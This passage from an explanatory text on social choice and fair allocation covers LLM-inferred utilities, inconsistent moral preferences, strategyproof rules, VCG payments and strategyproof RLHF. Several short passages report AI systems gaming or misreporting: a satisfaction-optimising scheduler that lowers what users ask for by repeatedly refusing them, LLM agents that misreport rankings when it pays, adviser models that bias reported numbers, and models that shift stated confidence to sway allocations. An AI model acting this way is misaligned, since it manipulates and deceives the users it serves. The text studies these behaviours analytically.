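A system can also leave a gap open instead of filling it arbitrarily. Suppose Training can say only that schedule C is worth between 5 and 20 to it. C's total is then between 185 and 200, compared with 195 for A and 145 for B. B is still last, but the system can't rank A against C until Training thinks harder or someone accepts a tie. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest such ranges as one way to show users a hard choice that a single number would hide.

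### From a paragraph to a list of utilities

Rusak and colleagues tried to fill the gaps with a language model. Before ranking the tasks, each participant wrote a short guide for a friend who would pick tasks on their behalf. One participant ruled out anything that needed a microphone or webcam, and another avoided tasks about animals after seeing upsetting material in one. Such guidance also applies to tasks that were not on the list.

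The researchers gave a utility of 1 to the task the participant had ranked first. The language model gave 0 to the task that seemed to fit the description worst. For every other task, the model estimated the probability p at which the participant would be indifferent between doing that task for certain and a lottery with a chance p of the favourite and 1 − p of the worst. That probability became the task's utility. For example, a task is worth 0.6 to someone who would swap it for a 60 per cent chance of their favourite, but not for a smaller chance.

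The resulting rankings agreed with participants' own lists much better than chance, and agreed most for people who had made the most moves. The researchers infer that some of the remaining disagreement comes from unfinished lists. This is plausible, but people who sort carefully may also write clearer descriptions.

To test whether the utilities lead to better allocations, Rusak and colleagues placed each participant in two simulated markets of 50 people. In the crowded one, the other 49 had the most similar rankings, so many people wanted the same tasks. In the uncrowded one, they had the most different rankings. Three procedures then assigned tasks in each market:

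- random serial dictatorship, using participants' own rankings
- the Hylland–Zeckhauser market, using the language model's utilities
- a single application, in which each participant applied for one task and a random draw settled any conflict.

Two days later, 704 of the participants returned and chose between the tasks that the three procedures had given them in one of the markets, without knowing which procedure had produced which task. In uncrowded markets, about 45 per cent chose the task from the single application and about 35 per cent chose the one from serial dictatorship. In crowded markets, the single application's share fell to about 30 per cent and serial dictatorship came first, although the match based on the language model was much more popular than in uncrowded markets.

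The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that participants prefer the language model's matches over simpler alternatives when competition is high. The results support only the weaker claim that these matches become relatively more attractive as competition increases. The experiment also can't separate the quality of the utilities from the quality of the market, because the market used only the model's utilities and serial dictatorship used only people's own rankings. Running serial dictatorship on both sets of preferences would have helped. People who lost the draw for their single application had no task from that method to choose, which probably explains part of the method's decline in crowded markets.

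In the simulations, the market gave much higher total utility under crowding, but the researchers measured this with the same utilities that the market had used to assign the tasks. The market would therefore have scored well even if the language model had misread everyone. Rusak and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity and reply that the utilities agree closely with people's top choices. The very top choice agrees by design, since the researchers took it from the participant's own list. The market also did well under crowding when they judged it by participants' own rankings, which is better evidence. The paper discloses that Horton co-founded a company that uses generative AI for research and that Manning has a financial interest in it.

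Some researchers are trying to learn people's preferences without asking them. *Revealing life preferences through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) explores whether models trained on large amounts of human writing can reveal stable preferences about life outcomes that are hard to measure with surveys. Even if this works for people in general, an allocator would still need to know how a particular user differs.

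### Errors in reporting preferences for courses

People can also know what they want but report it inaccurately. This is a serious risk when universities allocate places on courses, because students have too many possible timetables to rank. One system works much like the Hylland–Zeckhauser market, except that students buy places on courses rather than chances of getting them. Students report a value for each course and can add a bonus or a penalty for taking two particular courses together.

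Suppose a student values finance at 70, accounting at 50 and marketing at 45, but finance and accounting overlap so much that taking both is worth 40 less than the sum. Finance with accounting is then worth 80 to her, and finance with marketing is worth 115. If she forgets to enter the penalty, the system scores finance with accounting at 120 and may give her that pair, which she likes less. Her mistake can also push up the price of accounting for students who want it more.

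Budish and Kessler (2022), in *Can Market Participants Report Their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, tested this system on students' real preferences for course schedules, whereas most experiments of this kind assign participants their preferences. On average, students were happier with its schedules than with those from the existing bidding system, and found it fairer. The University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School then adopted it.

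The experiment therefore shows that a rule using imperfect reports can still outperform an existing procedure. It doesn't show that the reports were accurate, and rules that benefit more from detailed preferences are also harmed more by errors in them. Where a simple procedure already gives most people their first choice, as in the uncrowded task markets, the extra questions may not be worth asking.

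### A cycle inside one person's head

Even someone who can compare every pair of options may do so inconsistently. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. Many ignored differences they considered small. One participant first compared how many years of life each patient would gain, and considered the patients' dependents only if those numbers were close.

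This is a sensible way to simplify a hard decision, but it can produce a cycle. Suppose someone follows that rule and treats a difference of less than five years as close.

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 17 | 1 |
| 3 | 14 | 2 |

Patients 1 and 2 are close on years, so patient 2 wins by having a dependent. Patient 3 beats patient 2 for the same reason. But patients 1 and 3 are six years apart, so patient 1 beats patient 3.

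People with consistent rankings can produce a Condorcet cycle only if they disagree. Here, 100 people using the same rule could agree on every comparison and still produce a cycle. No collective ranking could then satisfy even weak Pareto, because following the unanimous view on any two of the pairs would mean contradicting it on the third.

A reward model would hide this cycle. If people compare each pair equally often, an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit gives all three patients the same score, since each wins one comparison and loses one. The equal scores would look like indifference to developers, although everyone had a firm opinion on every pair. Asking people to choose from all three patients at once would give the system an answer, but people might need a different rule to make that choice. Keswani and colleagues did not test for cycles, so their interviews show only that people use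 rules that can cause them.

### The same questions for two weeks

Surveys usually ask each question once, so they can't show whether people would answer the same way again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another and asked them to choose between two imaginary kidney patients at a time. Each session had 60 pairs, and people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers repeated six pairs in every session, varying the order of the patients and their features to make the repetition harder to notice. They analysed only people who gave at least 300 answers, which left 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

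For each repeated pair of patients, they counted how often a person chose the one that person chose more often overall. The table shows the averages in the second study.

| Pair of patients | Answers favouring the more popular patient | Answers matching the person's own usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Three uncontroversial pairs | Over 99% | 99.0–99.6% |
| First controversial pair | 63.2% | 85.8% |
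| Second controversial pair | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Third controversial pair | 71.9% | 87.9% |

People therefore departed from their usual choice in 12 to 14 per cent of answers about the controversial pairs, and in 1 per cent or less about the others. The paper's abstract gives a range of about 10 to 18 per cent for controversial cases across both studies. These figures are only partly reassuring, because a person's more frequent choice always makes up at least 50 per cent of their answers. Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would match their own more frequent choice about 59 per cent of the time.

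People changed their answers most often when the patients were nearly equal according to a model of their own priorities. Haste does not seem to explain the changes. On the second controversial pair, people took an average of 13.7 seconds over answers that departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds over the rest. Complexity alone doesn't explain the changes either, since the patients in one of the uncontroversial pairs also differed in five features.

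This kind of wavering is most likely to change the group's decision in small, close votes. Suppose 54 people in 100 usually prefer one patient, 46 usually prefer the other, and everyone gives their usual answer 86 per cent of the time. The first patient would get an average of 54 × 0.86 + 46 × 0.14 = 52.9 votes, the same percentage as in the closest case, but the second patient would win about one survey in six by chance. With 10,000 people and the same proportions, random variation would almost never change the result.

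Asking more people doesn't correct the error when one side wavers more than the other. If 55 people mildly prefer the first patient and say so 70 per cent of the time, while 45 strongly prefer the second and say so 99 per cent of the time, the expected vote is 39 to 61 against the majority's preference. A designer who wants to maximise total utility might welcome this result, since wavering suggests a weak preference. One who wants every person's view to count equally should ask each person several times and record their usual answer.

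Instability also affects systems that learn a separate model of each person. Boerstler and colleagues trained models on single sessions and found that two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible pairs of patients in the second study. When they replaced people's answers with a fixed rule, agreement rose to only 89 per cent. So more than half of the disagreement would have arisen anyway, because the models learned from so few answers. Models of different people agreed 73 per cent of the time, surprisingly close to 80, but the researchers had trained those models on all of each person's sessions rather than one.

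The participants at 412 Food Rescue each answered 40 to 50 questions, fewer than one of these sessions included. Their models may partly reflect the day they answered. The kidney studies do not show how large this effect would be, because their participants were mostly Americans doing paid surveys and had no stake in the outcome. People who run food deliveries every week might answer more consistently. OpenAI and Duke University funded the research.

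### Noise, indifference and second thoughts

Averaging a person's repeated answers makes sense if the changes are noise, but less sense if the person has reconsidered. Four of the 20 people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while explaining their reasoning. One had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant should not count, then decided that they indicated the patient's quality of life. Averaging the two positions would give working hours half their later weight, which matches neither the participant's first view nor their later one.

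Six participants were unsure of some judgments, and some said more information about the patients might change their decision. Such people may answer differently on different days because they fill in the missing facts differently, even if their priorities stay the same. A fuller description of the patients would help them more than repeating the question.

A person who switches back and forth between two nearly equal patients is probably uncertain or indifferent, while one who changes once, gives a reason and sticks to the new answer has probably reconsidered. Boerstler and colleagues' results look more like uncertainty or indifference, although they did not establish the cause. Few of the changes seem to have been slips, because when participants in the second study were asked to confirm their choice, they went back in fewer than 2 per cent of trials for each repeated pair.

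Preference data alone often can't distinguish these cases. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that models of preferences tend to treat every change as equally valid, because they leave out the reasons that would justify some changes and not others. A system could record people's reasons, show them their conflicting answers and ask which they stand by. But having to explain their answers may shift people towards whatever is easiest to justify.

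Someone who is truly indifferent is fine with either answer, but the kidney patients are not indifferent, as Boerstler and colleagues point out. If people are forced to answer, which patient gets the kidney can depend on a passing mood. Allowing "no preference" would let the system settle these cases by a rule chosen in advance, such as a lottery or waiting time.

Boerstler and colleagues accept that a single survey may be adequate when stakes are low or people have clear preferences, but they advise against basing policies on grave matters such as kidney allocation on surveys that never test for change. People are least reliable on questions where they find the options nearly equal, which is a problem for learned models because those questions also reveal the most about how people weigh one feature against another.

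### Preferences about what other people get

Users may also report nosy preferences, which are about other people's shares or the fairness of the whole allocation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish *welfare preferences*, which concern only a person's own benefit, from *all-things-considered preferences*, which include social and moral concerns. For example, most users might enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories but think, all things considered, that it shouldn't. An answer to "which would you prefer?" could express either kind.

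Combining people's preferences about their own benefit with their preferences about other people's can count the same benefit more than once. Suppose an allocation is worth 10 to Ana and 4 to Ben for their own use, and each also cares half as much about the other's overall utility as about their own benefit. Ana's utility is then 10 plus half of Ben's, and Ben's is 4 plus half of Ana's, which gives 16 for Ana and 12 for Ben, a total of 28 instead of 14. Under a utilitarian rule, the two friends' interests now count twice as much as those of a third user who cares only about himself. Spite has the opposite effect, letting users reduce the weight given to somebody they dislike.

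Ignoring preferences about other people altogether would also be a mistake. A parent's concern for a child is part of what that parent values, and a food charity wants to know what people think about other people's need. The designer can separately ask users what they would gain and how the system should divide resources. Answers to the first question can go into a welfare function, and answers to the second can help the designer choose that function.

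### Preferences that follow the allocation

People who have long received little may stop expecting more. Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have both argued that preferences adapt to what is available, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note. Such *adaptive preferences* can make an unfair allocation appear fair under any rule that relies on reported satisfaction.

Suppose two pantries serve equally needy groups of the same size, but one has been getting 20 crates a week and the other 5. A new system gives them 15 and 10. The pantry that lost crates rates the result 4 out of 10, while the one that gained them rates it 9. Maximin, which maximizes the lowest rating, would move crates back to the pantry that already has more, restoring most of the old inequality even though the rule is meant to protect the worst-off. Maximizing the sum of the ratings may well do the same, because the other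 pantry's rating has almost no room to rise.

Counting meals per client instead of satisfaction would avoid this, but somebody has to decide that meals matter more than the satisfaction pantries report. That judgment is easy for food but harder for something like meeting times. A colleague who always takes the 8:00 slot may have given up asking for a better one or come to enjoy early meetings.

An allocating system can also shape the preferences it later collects. If the scheduler gives the Experiments team only night-time slots for six months, the team may automate its jobs and reorganise its work around those hours. It would then honestly report that it prefers nights. If the scheduler had given it mornings, it might have come to prefer those. The team would approve of either timetable once it was in place, so its approval is weak evidence of which was better to begin with.

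Such adjustment is often useful, since people can plan around a predictable schedule. It is more worrying if developers train the system to raise reported satisfaction, because the system can do that by lowering what people ask for. A scheduler might learn to keep refusing the Training team's requests for 50 GPUs until the team stops planning large models and reports that it is content with 30. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system which optimises people's current preferences may shift or manipulate them. Even a system's comments may have some effect on preferences. Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people's judgments about kidney patients varied with the feedback they received and its source.

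One partial solution is to aim for *informed preferences*, the ones people would have if they knew more. This works when someone changes their mind because they learned a fact. It doesn't settle cases like the night-time slots, where the team is no better informed after the change than before. The system could combine a person's past, present and future preferences, but choosing how to weight them is another aggregation problem, within one person. A developer can at least record what people wanted before the system started, and look closely at any rise in satisfaction that comes from people asking for less.

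### Whether preferences are the right basis

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw the more radical conclusion that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is only a thin summary of what matters to someone. Suppose two volunteers both choose a nearby shelter over a distant pantry, one because the drive is shorter and the other because the shelter's clients are poorer. Their recorded preferences are identical, but they would disagree if the shelter's clients were richer than the pantry's.

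The argument applies to much of AI research. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in for them. IEAI (2026), a German institute for AI ethics, also stresses that some types of preference reflect people's needs much better than others.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their role, which everyone with a stake would negotiate and agree on. The systems would still use preferences as information, but would no longer aim to satisfy as many as possible. In the copyright example, the agreed standard might give copyright holders a veto even if most users wanted the stories. When people judge whether an output is harmful, the standard might give most weight to the judgments of those the harm would affect.

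One reply is that this only moves the disagreement, because people have conflicting preferences about standards too. The operators and funders of British research computing, for example, disagreed about what makes an allocation fair. If people vote on the standards, Arrow's theorem applies to that vote. If everyone has to agree, anyone who benefits from the current arrangement can block a change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that negotiation, unlike a ballot, lets people offer reasons and compromises, but it does not guarantee agreement.

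*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) accepts the criticism of preferences but raises a different objection to the remedy. It argues that negotiation among people with bad values may endorse those values, and that AI systems need a non-negotiable minimum standard. Someone would still have to decide what belongs in that minimum, and people who disagreed would have no vote on it.

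Preferences also give users some protection against designers who think they know best. A food bank that dismisses a pantry's request as merely adaptive may be correcting an injustice or ignoring what the pantry's staff know, and it would be harder to tell which without the request.

The dispute matters less for narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept that preferences can work well when people are willing to trade off their aims, as when they buy groceries or plan a trip. Choosing meeting slots and much of the scheduling on a GPU cluster fit that description. Kidney allocation does not, and food donation is somewhere in between.

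A system can also use agreed standards for some parts of a decision and preferences for the rest. On the cluster, the teams could first agree that Service always gets enough GPUs to keep its product running, then let the scheduler use reported values to divide what remains. If Service later misjudged its needs or got used to asking for too little, it would lose some spare capacity, but its customers could still use the product.

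## Users who report strategically

A team that knows exactly what it needs can also gain by reporting something else. Suppose five teams choose a maintenance day with the Borda rule. Three rank the days Monday, Wednesday, Friday, and two rank them Wednesday, Monday, Friday.

| Reports | Monday | Wednesday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 | 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 | 0 |
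| The two teams report Wednesday, Friday, Monday | 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6 | 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 | 2 × 1 = 2 |

The two teams turn an 8–7 defeat into a 7–6 win by pretending to like Monday least. The system can't detect the lie, since other teams might honestly hold the same ranking. The three teams can also lie, by reporting Monday, Friday, Wednesday. Monday then wins with 6 points, and Friday, which all five teams like least, comes second with 5, ahead of Wednesday with 4.

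### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is *strategyproof* if no user can gain by misreporting preferences, whatever the others report. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that a voting rule must be a dictatorship if it meets all of these conditions:

- It picks one winner from the users' rankings, without using chance.
- Users may rank the options in any order.
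- At least three options can win.
- It is strategyproof.

The dictator is a user whose favourite among the possible winners always wins. One proof builds a collective ranking from a strategyproof rule and applies Arrow's theorem to it. To compare Monday with Wednesday, we move both days to the top of every team's ranking, keep each team's order between them, and see which one the rule picks. Because the rule is strategyproof, the collective ranking satisfies independence, and Arrow's theorem then implies a dictator.

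Dropping any of the first three conditions allows other strategyproof rules. With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof, because voting for the worse option can only help it win. With single-peaked preferences, choosing the median is strategyproof. In the earlier vote on how much of the cluster to hold back for urgent jobs, the teams' ideals were 5, 10 and 40 per cent. The team that wants 40 can't raise the median by asking for 90. If the system took the average instead, that team could raise the result from about 18 per cent to 38 by asking for 100. A rule that uses chance can pick one user at random and follow that user's preferences, which also gives nobody a reason to lie.

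The theorem shows only that some user could gain by lying under some preference profile. It doesn't show how often this happens or whether users would notice the opportunity.

### Choosing from a menu

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use a general principle that helps explain why dividing resources allows more strategyproof rules than voting does. A rule is strategyproof exactly when each user gets their favourite item from a menu that their own report can't change. In a vote, everyone's choice from their menu has to be the same winner, which is very restrictive. When users receive separate shares and care only about their own, they can choose different things from different menus.

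Under serial dictatorship, users pick in turn from whatever earlier users have left, so a user can't gain options by lying. The drawback is that a fixed order always favours the same people. Drawing the order by lot gives everyone equal chances, though the results can still be unequal. The lottery can also produce less welfare than another allocation would, as when all three colleagues would have preferred to give Cleo the 11:00 slot for certain.

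Dominant resource fairness, which equalises each user's largest fraction of any resource, prevents users from gaining by a different kind of lie, misreporting the size of their tasks. In the earlier cluster with 9 processors and 18 GB of memory, the first user's tasks need 1 processor and 4 GB each, and the second user's need 3 processors and 1 GB. If the scheduler gave both users the same number of tasks, each would run 2.25. If the first user described every two tasks as one, the scheduler would allow 1.8 of these double tasks, and the user would run 3.6 real ones. *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance Through Proportional Fairness* (2014) notes that this simple form of max-min fairness is not strategyproof, and that weighting users by their dominant shares corrects the problem.

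Under dominant resource fairness, bundling tasks changes nothing, because the rule compares fractions of the cluster. Overstating one need backfires. If the first user claims 8 GB per task, the user gets 1.8 processors and 14.4 GB, enough for only 1.8 tasks instead of 3. Metin (2025), in *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness*, reports that inflated demands can still win users more resources. This could be consistent with the standard proof, which counts only resources that a user can use. In the example, the lie raises the first user's memory from 12 GB to 14.4 GB, but the extra memory is useless without more processors.

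The drawback is that total welfare can be far below the maximum, as Lou and Luo showed. Some hardware may also stand idle. *No justified complaints* (2011) gives an example in which average utilisation under the rule is close to two thirds, which is lower than under the paper's own definition of fairness.

Maximising the product of users' values is not strategyproof. A user can't gain by multiplying every value by ten, but can sometimes gain by changing the proportions between values. In the earlier case with three items, user 1 values them at 8, 1 and 1, and user 2 values them at 6, 3 and 1. With honest reports, user 1 gets item 1 and user 2 gets the other two, which are worth 4 to user 2. Suppose user 2 instead reports 9, 0.5 and 0.5. Giving item 1 to user 2 and the other two to user 1 now produces 2 × 9 = 18, while the original allocation produces only 8 × 1 = 8. User 2 therefore gets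 item 1, which is really worth 6 to them, and user 1's value drops from 8 to 2.

### How people have gamed allocation rules

Cluster users do look for ways to get more resources by misrepresenting their needs. Ghodsi and colleagues give two anecdotes from operators. A Yahoo cluster had separate slots for the "map" and "reduce" stages of data-processing jobs. One user noticed that map slots were in short supply and wrote jobs that did the map work during a long reduce stage. Another search company offered dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, and users added infinite loops to their code to make the machines look busy.

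*An Efficient and Fair Multi-Resource Allocation Mechanism for Heterogeneous Servers* (2017) argues that strategyproofness is unnecessary in many private clusters, where users cooperate. That may be true of a small team whose members can see each other's jobs. But the people in these anecdotes were apparently sharing hardware within one company, so a common employer doesn't ensure cooperation. The infinite loops also show a limit of strategyproof rules. These rules remove the incentive to misstate preferences, but they don't stop users from faking whatever else the system measures.

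Boston's public schools are a clearer case of an organisation changing its rule. The city used to assign as many children as possible to their first-choice schools, then fill the remaining places with second choices, and so on. A child who missed out on a popular first choice could find their second choice already full. A local parents' group discussed how to avoid this, for example by ranking a less popular school first. Families who didn't know to do this lost places to those who did.

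In 2005 the city decided to switch to *deferred acceptance*, in which every place is provisional until the end, so a school can drop a child it has accepted if a child with higher priority applies later. Ranking a popular school first therefore no longer hurts a child's chances at the second choice, and families have no reason to misreport their preferences.

### Paying for the effect on others

Payments can make honesty the best policy even when everyone has to share one outcome. The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism* chooses the option with the highest total value and charges each user for the loss that their participation causes the others. For the three cluster schedules, schedule A has the highest total, 195. If the teams' values are in money, the payments are:

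| Team | Highest total for the other two teams | Their total under A | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 180, under C | 95 | 85 |
| Service | 190, under A | 190 | 0 |
| Experiments | 125, under B | 105 | 20 |

Schedule C is worth 100 to Experiments and A is worth 90, so Experiments prefers C. Without payments, it could get C by reporting that A is worth only 80. A's total would fall to 185, and C would win with 190. With payments, the same lie would make Experiments pay 125 − 90 = 35, leaving it with 100 − 35 = 65. If it reported honestly, it would keep 90 − 20 = 70.

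In general, a team's value minus its payment equals the total value of the chosen schedule minus an amount that the team's own report can't affect. Each team therefore does best when the system has the correct numbers.

This solution gives richer users more influence. If Training's budget is ten times as large as Service's, it may pay ten times as much for the same benefit, and the system will treat that benefit as ten times as valuable. The teams in this example also pay a total of 105. The company can't simply refund each team's payment, because that would restore the incentive to lie.

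Ensuring that users report truthfully can make the outcome much worse when the aim is something other than the highest total. In one standard problem, the owners of n machines privately know how long each job would take on their machine, and the scheduler wants to finish the last job as early as possible. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reports that researchers established in 2023 that, in the worst case, the best truthful method that doesn't use chance takes n times as long as the optimal schedule.

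Systems that collect feedback repeatedly can also reward honesty with influence. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes a method meant to give people who rate a model's outputs more influence or money in the long run if they answer honestly. This makes most sense when answers can be more or less accurate. If people want different things, a system that rewards agreement could take influence away from an honest minority.

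### Averages, medians and the Moral Machine

Averaging people's ratings rewards exaggeration, just as averaging the teams' ideal percentages does. The Moral Machine website asked visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used 18 million answers from 1.3 million people to learn how much weight each person gave to features such as the age of those at risk. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies what happens if the system averages everyone's weights.

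They assume that there are two groups, that everyone in a group has the same preferences, and that the squares of each person's weights add up to 1. For example, suppose 60 people at a food charity care only about recipients' need and 40 care only about how close the recipients are. If everyone reports honestly, the average weights are 0.6 for need and 0.4 for closeness. When the groups disagree about two recipients, the minority gets its way about 37 per cent of the time, slightly less than its share of the population. The shortfall grows as the groups' preferences move further apart.

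If the groups report strategically, the majority can cancel out the minority completely:

| | Need | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Each majority member reports | 0.75 | −0.67 |
| Each minority member reports | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0 |

The majority pretends to prefer distant recipients, so the system ignores distance. The minority can do no better than report honestly. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups reach a stable pair of reports, where neither can gain by changing its own, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are similar in size and have nearly opposite preferences, no stable pair exists. These results assume that each group can anticipate the other's report, which visitors to a website usually can't.

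Taking the median removes the incentive to exaggerate when there is only one feature. If there are several, taking the median of each feature's weight separately can discard everyone's preferences. For example, if three users each care about a different feature, with weights (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median for every feature is 0, and the system gives no weight to anything they care about. In the food charity example, the separate medians follow the majority, even when everyone is honest.

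The guarantee of honesty also weakens. A group can sometimes gain by lying together even when no individual can. An individual may also gain by lying if what they want for one feature depends on another. Another extension, the *geometric median*, is the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's weights, but it isn't generally strategyproof.

If the system followed one person drawn at random for each decision, the minority would get 40 per cent of the decisions and nobody would have a reason to lie. Feffer and colleagues cite the old objection that this leaves too much to chance. A city might accept this method for thousands of small decisions but not for a single momentous one.

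### What honest feedback costs in training

Developers who train AI systems on human comparisons face the same problem. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single strategic person can almost completely ruin the result of one existing method by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. No one else's answers counteract the claim, so that feature can decide which output the system prefers.

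Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k people giving feedback, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, which is 1 per cent with 100 people. The proof turns the training problem into a vote, where strategyproof rules either follow a fixed person or choose between two fixed outputs. Welfare can be low under either type of rule, because everyone else may dislike that person's favourite, or both outputs may be bad for everybody.

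Typical losses are much smaller. Wojtowicz and colleagues used real answers to compare a random dictatorship with the choices that maximise total utility, measuring utility relative to choosing at random.

| Source of the answers | Welfare lost by random dictatorship |
|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment, comparisons of language models' responses | 26.0% |
| 412 Food Rescue | 31.0% |
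| Moral Machine | 41.8% |

The loss was smaller where people agreed more. In the worst case it has no useful limit, because a random dictatorship will usually choose what the majority wants, even when the majority's preferences are weak and a few people very strongly want something else. The table may overstate how much utility strategyproofness loses in practice, because it compares against a system that maximises total utility using honest answers, and such a system gives people a reason to lie.

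Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary reward-model training is strategyproof under idealised conditions: people always choose the output they prefer, the system faces the same mix of questions in use as in training, and it picks between two outputs with the probabilities that the fitted scores predict. In effect, the system then answers each question as a randomly drawn person would. If it always picks the output with the highest score instead, it acts more like a Borda vote. An and Du (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that people can gain by misreporting under this hidden Borda rule.

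Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that is nearly strategyproof. Their method estimates each person's weights, takes the median for each feature and chooses cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates. The possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each person answers. Welfare approaches the maximum as both the number of people and n grow, but doubling the number of people requires four times as many answers from each to keep the estimation error under control. The method also requires that the system can adjust each feature independently and that the median weight is close to the average. The second condition would fail if a large minority cared much more than everyone else.

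### Agents that bid and report for their users

Users may let AI agents report their preferences for them, and these agents could spot strategic opportunities that people miss. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same budget of virtual currency and bids for shared resources, such as computing power. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The auction succeeds if the result is envy-free, meaning that no user would prefer another user's resources and leftover currency to their own.

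Equal budgets remove the advantage of wealth but also weaken the incentive for honesty. Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments work because users value the money they keep. If virtual currency is worthless after the auction, an agent may as well spend all of it, and its best bids depend on how the others bid. Letting agents save currency for later requests, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest, would restore some of its value. They also acknowledge that more capable agents may bid more effectively, and that people without agents would need another way to have their preferences counted.

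Skilled agents don't necessarily make lying more common. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash submit rankings in small markets, such as five students applying to five schools. The agents knew everyone's preferences, which should make profitable lies easier to find. The table compares the agents with people in earlier experiments.

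| Rule | Strategyproof? | Honest reports by AI agents | Honest reports by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| A more efficient variant of deferred acceptance | No | 87% | About 70% |

Under Boston's old rule, the agents often misreported, and those who did tended to get better matches. The agents therefore seem more sensitive than people to whether misreporting helps them. They sometimes misjudged this, since Gemini was typically honest only 70 to 90 per cent of the time under *top trading cycles*, another strategyproof rule. The comparison with people is also loose for random serial dictatorship, because the instructions differed.

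Other tests give mixed results. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested eight models as advisers who benefit if the listener acts on a slightly inflated number. Without hints, the models added their bias to the true number, and a listener could easily subtract that bias. Given a hint about the best vague message in theory, the strongest model worked it out in 84 to 99 per cent of cases. But honesty was also more rewarding than deception in this test, so it doesn't show what the models would do if deception were more rewarding.

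*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) asked models to report their confidence again after they learned that their answers would affect an allocation. Under one payment scheme that rewards accuracy, reported confidence still shifted by 0.070, and 51.6 per cent of reports crossed the allocation's cutoff.

Rules that are only approximately strategyproof are especially vulnerable to more capable agents. Some developers train neural networks to run auctions and test them by searching for profitable lies. An and Du point out that a weak search can miss such lies, so an auction that appears strategyproof in training may fail when bidders search harder.

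### Whether large groups solve the problem

A common reply is that one user among thousands has too little influence to gain much by lying. Suppose 10,000 users rank three options at random and the system adds up Borda points. Any two options will typically end up more than 100 points apart, but a user who keeps their favourite in first place can change its lead over a rival by only one point. Similarly, one buyer among thousands in a market hardly affects prices, so they usually do best to report honestly and buy the best share within their budget.

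This reply is less convincing if many users tell the same lie. In Feffer and colleagues' model, members of the majority don't need to conspire, because each has the same reason to exaggerate. AI agents could make shared misreports more common, since thousands of people might use the same assistant and send the same misreport without knowing it.

Having many users also offers little protection against strategic reporting when one report can decide a question that nobody else cares about, as in Kleine Buening and colleagues' example. And many allocation problems involve few people. For example, three teams share the company's cluster, and at 412 Food Rescue each employee's model had about 15 per cent of the vote.

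## Options that multiply, depend on one another or change

Users can sometimes change a result without misreporting their preferences, by adding an option. Suppose five teams choose between two schedules, A and B, and A wins because three teams prefer it. Someone then proposes B2, identical to B except that one small job starts five minutes later. Every team ranks B2 just below B.

| Ranking | A | B | B2 |
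|---|---|---|---|
| Three teams: A, B, B2 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 0 |
| Two teams: B, B2, A | 0 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Borda points | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B now wins by 7 points to 6. Adding Friday had the same effect in the earlier vote on maintenance days. But Friday was a real alternative, so its place in a ranking carried some information, whereas the place of B2 carries almost none. With ten such copies instead of one, B would lead by 19 points.

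Copies hurt an option when a vote counts only first choices. If someone proposed a copy of A, the three teams that favour A might split their votes between the two versions.

Voting theorists call two options *clones* if every user ranks them next to each other. A rule is *independent of clones* if removing one clone doesn't change the result, except that the other clone wins if the removed one would have won. Few rules pass this test. Two that do are instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, and Ranked Pairs, which accepts majority victories from the largest margin down and skips any that would complete a cycle.

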